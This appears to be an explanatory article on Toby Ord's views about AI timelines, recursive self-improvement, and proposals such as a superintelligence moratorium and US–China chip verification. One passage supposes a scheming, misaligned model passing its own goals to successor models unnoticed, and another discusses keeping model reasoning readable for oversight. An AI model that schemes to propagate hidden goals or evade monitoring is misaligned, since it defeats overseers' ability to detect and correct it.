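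Another possible delay comes after the breakthrough. Tom Reed, a new host at 80,000 Hours, had argued that AI couldn't become superintelligent inside a data centre because it has to learn many skills by doing them. Ord distinguished intelligence from skill, saying that a superintelligent system might leave the data centre like a brilliant graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He guessed that reaching senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

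Wiblin thought that AI might learn much faster than people do, practise in simulations, or pool the experience of thousands of copies. Ord agreed that pooling would help with rare kinds of client, but a thousand copies working during the same year still won't have experienced a once-in-a-decade crash. This argument seems better suited to predicting when AI will change the economy than when it will become dangerous, since a system could threaten people without being able to run a company like Apple.

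### Would self-improving AI cause an explosion?

Many of the shortest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. When Wiblin asked Ord whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, Ord said "No", then softened his answer to "unlikely".

His main reason was that AI research involves much more than programming. Researchers also have to decide what to try and find design changes that overcome unsolved problems, and he had seen little evidence that AI could do this. He said even instantaneous programming might not change the timelines much. If programming takes up half of a research project, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. Ord added that some of the thinking behind major discoveries seems to happen on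 walks, in the shower or during sleep, and AI doesn't speed those up.

If AI could replace human researchers entirely, Ord thought an intelligence explosion would be "quite plausible", but not certain. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress might slow from the start. Theorists also debate whether growth would be exponential or even faster, with a curve that heads to infinity on a particular date. Ord thought this distinction mattered less than it seems, because nearly everyone expects intelligence to level off somewhere, and because an exponential can double every week or every decade. His colleague Tom Davidson's best guess was about five years of progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Ord said that fitting the previous five years of progress into one would have been very disruptive but manageable, but that the next five years of progress might not be manageable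 at that speed.

Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He takes the possibility seriously because AI research might be mostly hill climbing, meaning that researchers make small changes and keep whatever works. An AI system would need speed and patience for that, but not great originality.

### Mathematics after the autumn's proofs

Ord used mathematics to show how much of a job can remain after AI learns its most visible part. His example was Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model had disproved. It concerns how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but the model found a slightly better one using ideas from another area of mathematics. Ord was impressed, especially by the new connection between the two areas.

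But he asked Wiblin to imagine a machine that could settle any mathematical statement in a microsecond. If it worked through every possible statement, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance conjecture, so someone has to choose which questions are interesting. Someone also has to invent the fields in which people can ask them, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord considered this the more important part of mathematics and said AI had not shown that it could do it. Calculators had already taken over work that filled something like half of mathematicians' time, without making them redundant. Wiblin expected AI to learn the rest soon, and Ord said it might.

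In July, Ord described AI as starting to prove nontrivial theorems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) recounts that by October, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain computational problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, in five pages, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

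People had chosen both of these questions long before, so the proofs don't refute what Ord said about choosing questions and inventing fields. But they make his distinction less reassuring, because AI went from simpler theorems to some of the hardest open problems within months, and nobody can infer from the distinction how long choosing questions and inventing fields will remain beyond AI. The distinction also isn't sharp, since a construction that someone invents for one proof can start a new field.

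### AI research since July 2026

The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. This is rapid improvement at work that goes beyond typing in programs, and it weakens the case for Ord's doubts about AI research. But staff still chose the tasks, and he had been most doubtful about AI deciding what to try.

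A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). That is close to what Ord had predicted about faster programming. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, which count completed tasks, not the speed of the whole laboratory. Wiblin had also suggested that a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace as the easy improvements ran out. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, later called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

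The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave much more weight to signs of a speed-up. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In July, Ord gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2029. These forecasts are about different events, but the events aren't different enough to explain the gap. Ord thinks an explosion would be quite plausible once AI replaced the best researchers, so if that happens in 2027, his 20% by 2031 looks too low.

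Not long before, the same group had pushed its dates back by one or two years after finding that it had left out how much harder each successive improvement becomes. Forecasts that change this much within a year support Ord's case for a broad range. But they are no reason to keep the middle of that range fixed at 2038, because anyone who gives weight to experts who disagree should update their own estimate when those experts change theirs.

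## What Ord thinks should be done

Ord's proposals have become more drastic as he has come to expect advanced AI sooner. In *The Precipice* (2020), he recommended technical research on alignment, international collaboration on safety and work on how to govern advanced AI, none of which would have stopped anyone from building it. In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. However, he recalls considering a moratorium on self-improving AI about 15 years earlier.

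### Bigger questions in 2025

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord complained that people working on AI policy had become absorbed in details, such as how to write a particular compute threshold, because they considered only what politicians would accept now. He wanted some of them to ask what place AI should have in society, and sketched four possibilities:

- Companies own AI systems and rent out their labour, as they do today. Ord said this would be something like slavery if the systems were like people, though he wasn't claiming that they are.
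- AI systems become legal persons, as corporations are. They could own assets, look for work and pay for their own chips. The economy might gain, but they might also outcompete people.
- Only vetted workers use AI directly, as only vetted workers handle nuclear fuel, and everyone else buys the drugs and other products that result. This would help keep AI away from terrorists.
- Everyone gets the same AI assistant, so that no small group gains too much power from it.

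Ord didn't choose between them, but he argued for a public conversation about a moratorium on AI beyond human level, citing two precedents. After scientists cloned sheep, many were uneasy about cloning people. They discussed it in public and set the idea aside for the foreseeable future. Something similar happened with genetic changes that children would inherit. Ord imagined AI researchers starting in the same way, by shunning colleagues who worked on systems beyond human level. A company that cares about its scientific reputation, such as Google DeepMind, might then hold back, and regulation could follow for the rest. He also discussed the lessons of scientific moratoria on Forethought's podcast that year.

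He gave this a 5% to 10% chance of working, and admitted that the incentives to break such a rule were stronger for AI than for cloning. He still thought it worth trying, because it would remove many risks at once. If humanity went extinct and had to explain itself to St Peter, he said, it would get some sympathy for failing to stop an asteroid, but much less for building AI that it didn't know how to control.

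Some of his other suggestions were more modest. Companies could build and rehearse using emergency brakes that switch users to an older model if the current one turns out to be misaligned. He also suggested AI laws that expire after two years unless legislators renew them, in response to critics who feared that early laws would become outdated and impossible to remove.

### Four dangers of self-improving AI

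By 2026 Ord was worried about companies using AI to build its successors, even though he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He described four dangers:

1. Safety work could fall behind. Ord expects AI to speed up work on capabilities more than alignment research or governance, so people would be less prepared for each new level of capability.
2. A misaligned system could misalign its successors. If GPT-7 built GPT-8, which built GPT-9, any model in the line that had its own goals and could scheme would have a reason to pass those goals on.
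3. Society could lose the chance to learn from intermediate stages. Cars were slow and rare before they were fast and common, which gave people time to see the harm and make rules. If AI progress sped up fivefold, people might get 2032's model in 2027.
4. The leading company could pull much further ahead. A rival one year behind is normally only somewhat worse. If the leader makes five years of progress in one year, the same rival is about five years behind by the old measure. That encourages companies to race and gives the winner more power.

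Ord didn't say much about why AI would help capabilities more than safety. The claim is plausible for governance, since parliaments and treaty negotiations move at human speed, but less obvious for alignment research, much of which consists of programming and experiments, as in capabilities research.

Ord thought that different dangers might need different remedies. A limit on how much AI can improve each year would give society time to learn, but wouldn't stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successor. Keeping people involved in the work might help with that, but he wasn't sure that a safety team could tell if GPT-8 was misaligned and building a misaligned GPT-9.

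A complete ban on using AI to improve AI would be hard to enforce because companies have already started doing it. DeepMind, for example, used AI to find a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, a calculation that AI systems do constantly. Ord suggested that companies could instead agree on a limit on the computing they spend on automating their research. The exact limit would be arbitrary, but inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, at least in Western companies. Where a rule was vaguer, a panel of five judges could decide by majority whether someone had broken it.

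### A moratorium instead of a pause

A pause ends by default when the time is up, whereas a moratorium, as Ord uses the word, lasts until people decide to lift it. He also thinks "pause" implies that everyone wants superintelligence eventually, which isn't clear to him. He compared a moratorium to a parent's decision that the family won't go skydiving, which the parent can reverse if their child later shows them evidence that it's safe.

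Before anyone lifted the moratorium, Ord would want at least half the people on Earth to think superintelligence was a good idea. He also liked a suggestion from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that developers should meet the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers. But he wouldn't promise companies that they could go ahead after completing a fixed list of tasks, because perhaps nobody knows yet what belongs on the list.

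An open-ended ban would stay in force by default, unlike the expiring laws Ord suggested in 2025. The two proposals are consistent if a badly designed technical rule does more harm the longer it lasts, while creating superintelligence can't be undone. But an open-ended ban could outlast the reasons for it, particularly if nobody has agreed who decides when it ends. Ord has said more about the public support he would want than about how to measure it.

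In 2023 Ord signed an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Wiblin hadn't signed, and thought in hindsight that the pause would have achieved almost nothing, because the models weren't yet dangerous or good enough to help with safety research, and computing power would have kept growing. Ord had read "at least" to mean that the pause should continue until people were taking the problem seriously enough, though he granted that the letter was ambiguous.

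Ord signed the letter partly because it cited the Asilomar principles, which he had also signed, at the 2017 conference that produced them. One principle is that people should plan for advanced AI with as much care as its importance warrants. In 2023 the leading companies' alignment teams had about ten people each, which Ord thought was too few to prepare for one of the biggest events in human history.

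Another principle is that the effort to reduce a risk should be proportional to its expected harm. Ord applied it to his example of a 1% risk of extinction, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths, a harm on the scale of the Second World War. He thought companies were approaching a wartime effort in building data centres, but that nothing similar was happening on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all signed the same principles.

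This is a strong argument that people are doing too little about safety. It supports a moratorium only if safety work can't catch up while development continues. Someone who expects AI to save a great many lives would also want to weigh those lives against the 80 million.

Ord later signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence that didn't define an exact limit. He thought it was reasonable to settle the limit later, because people who haven't decided how far to go along a road can still agree that they don't want to reach its end.

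### Could a moratorium backfire?

Wiblin worried that an early ban would look like a false alarm, and that the backlash would make it harder to impose one when the danger was greater. Ord thought this was possible, but said a ban might also get easier to keep, because investors who had bet on unlimited progress would write off their losses and others would stop making the same bet. He didn't claim to know which would happen. He also doubted that anyone could choose the ideal moment, since governments might take a year to act after people started calling for a ban.

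Another objection is that chips would pile up during a moratorium, so progress would leap forward when it ended. Ord replied that governments could restrict chipmaking equipment too. The Dutch firm ASML may be the only company they would need to stop, because it makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Existing machines would keep printing them, though, so the stockpile would still grow, but more slowly.

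Wiblin also pointed out that trailing companies would catch up with the leaders, who would be stuck just below the limit, and this could make the race fiercer once the ban ended. Restricting ASML doesn't solve this, and Ord gave no separate answer. His preference for a moratorium without an end date helps a little, since companies can't prepare for a restart if they don't know when it will come.

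### An agreement between the US and China

In 2020 Ord told the Future of Life Institute that if one country held off, others might run ahead and create a similar risk. By 2025 he thought the US and China could both hold off on building superintelligence, because it was in neither country's interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Ord said the two countries weren't in one, because a country that cheats may destroy itself.

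That is right if the other country stays out of the race. If the other country is already racing, a government that holds back still faces most of the danger and will probably lose. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides do best by cooperating, but each will cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same. Ord's 2020 warning and his later optimism both reasonably describe this situation, which also explains why he considers verification the key step.

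Wiblin objected that the two governments might never fear AI more than they feared each other. Ord expected the danger to become obvious as AI gradually improved. With COVID, he had followed the early data closely, yet he cancelled his American book tour only about two weeks before anyone else would have. But he accepted that self-improving AI could skip the stages at which people would notice the danger. This complicates his plan, because he also thinks an early deal on self-improvement would be harder to get than a later one on superintelligence.

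American diplomats who have negotiated with China are often deeply sceptical that it will keep its promises, and Wiblin suspected the distrust was mutual. He added that military officials who hear about a dangerous technology usually want to get it first. Ord replied that the diplomats had become jaded over much less important issues, and would behave differently if their own lives depended on the result. But high stakes can also make both sides more suspicious.

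His argument against trying to get there first is stronger. His example was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the US uses its lead in AI to gain power over China. If a US AI system would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to threaten a nuclear strike before the US could switch it on. Ord said that Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield had created the same problem with the Soviet Union. He compared the strategy to moving a queen to a square where the opponent can take it and hoping they won't notice, and said he had heard that the essay had five Chinese translations.

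Ord thought that many people had dismissed verification after considering it for less than a day. During the Cold War, he said, the US and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half on their runways and dragged the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see. For AI, he suggested chips that report their location and stop working if someone blocks the signal. A simpler option is for each country to bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test the other country's chips and destroy them all. They could instead hand the chips to an international organisation for humanitarian work, with inspectors from both countries.

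These swaps would work even if neither country knew how many chips the other had. But swapping equal numbers favours the country with more chips. If the US had ten million chips and China had two million, giving up a million each would increase the American advantage from 5:1 to 9:1. China would probably demand cuts in proportion to each country's total, and negotiators would then need to know the totals. Swaps also can't show what either country is doing with the chips it keeps.

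### Moral norms and readable reasoning

The narrowest ban Ord and Wiblin discussed concerns chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. People can currently read much of this text, and Ord called that "manna from heaven" for safety, since nobody had planned it. Companies could lose this ability by training models on what their reasoning looks like, or by building models that do more of their thinking before they write anything.

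Ord said that someone who published a method that made AI more capable but its reasoning unreadable might have done the worst piece of research in history. He guessed that the gain might be roughly a halving of computing costs, which companies achieve every few months anyway. He wanted researchers from different companies to meet and agree not to do it, and then to turn the agreement into an industry standard. Companies might sign more readily if they only had to promise not to be first, but they would need a way to find out if someone else had broken the agreement. Wiblin suggested protecting whistleblowers.

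Ord hoped that researchers would come to find such work shameful, so that enforcement would matter less. He said that many intellectuals around 1900 expected people to breed or engineer better humans once they knew how, and that those intellectuals would be astonished that nobody does it now. He also argued that women won the vote in England partly because enough men came to believe it was right, which a theory of pure self-interest would not have predicted.

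Ord is right that analysts often underrate moral change, but his genetic example is less clear-cut than he suggested. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the norm survived. A norm against unreadable reasoning might not survive a similar breach, because every competitor could quickly copy a published method that saved money.

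### Planning without a date

A treaty could take many years to negotiate, but Ord argued in his March 2026 essay *Broad timelines* that many slow projects are worth starting. Founding an organisation, starting a research field or writing a book can take five years or more to produce results, but the benefits can be very large. Giving What We Can has attracted more than 10,000 members in 17 years, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done by donating alone.

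Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If a five-year project would do ten times as much good as a quicker alternative, but none if AI arrives first, its expected value is 10 × 0.8, or eight times that of the alternative. By this calculation, a five-year project is worth choosing whenever it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the quicker one.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years. Even if that made every slow project useless, the tenfold project would still be worth five times the quick one on average, so his disagreement with Ord depends more on his other reasons than on dates. He thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to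 make concrete plans for a world that resembles today's. He also expects most of that work to remain useful if AI takes longer.

Ord agreed with most of this and said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the chance of AI arriving first. He guessed that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should switch to something quicker about half the time. He also thought governments were making a bigger mistake in the other direction, by giving too little attention to the possibility of AI arriving soon. He said a town beside a volcano that might erupt in one year or in ten needs an evacuation plan now, but should also start building defences against the lava.

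Ord thought Greenblatt's reasons applied more to some people than to others. A theorist planning for the distant future might drift into unproductive work, but someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government job on AI by 2035 has good reason to pursue it. Ord also thought Bengio should continue his search for AI designs with stronger safety guarantees, even though it may take years. If governments eventually consider delaying superintelligence, the prospect of a safer way to get its benefits later may make them more willing to do so.
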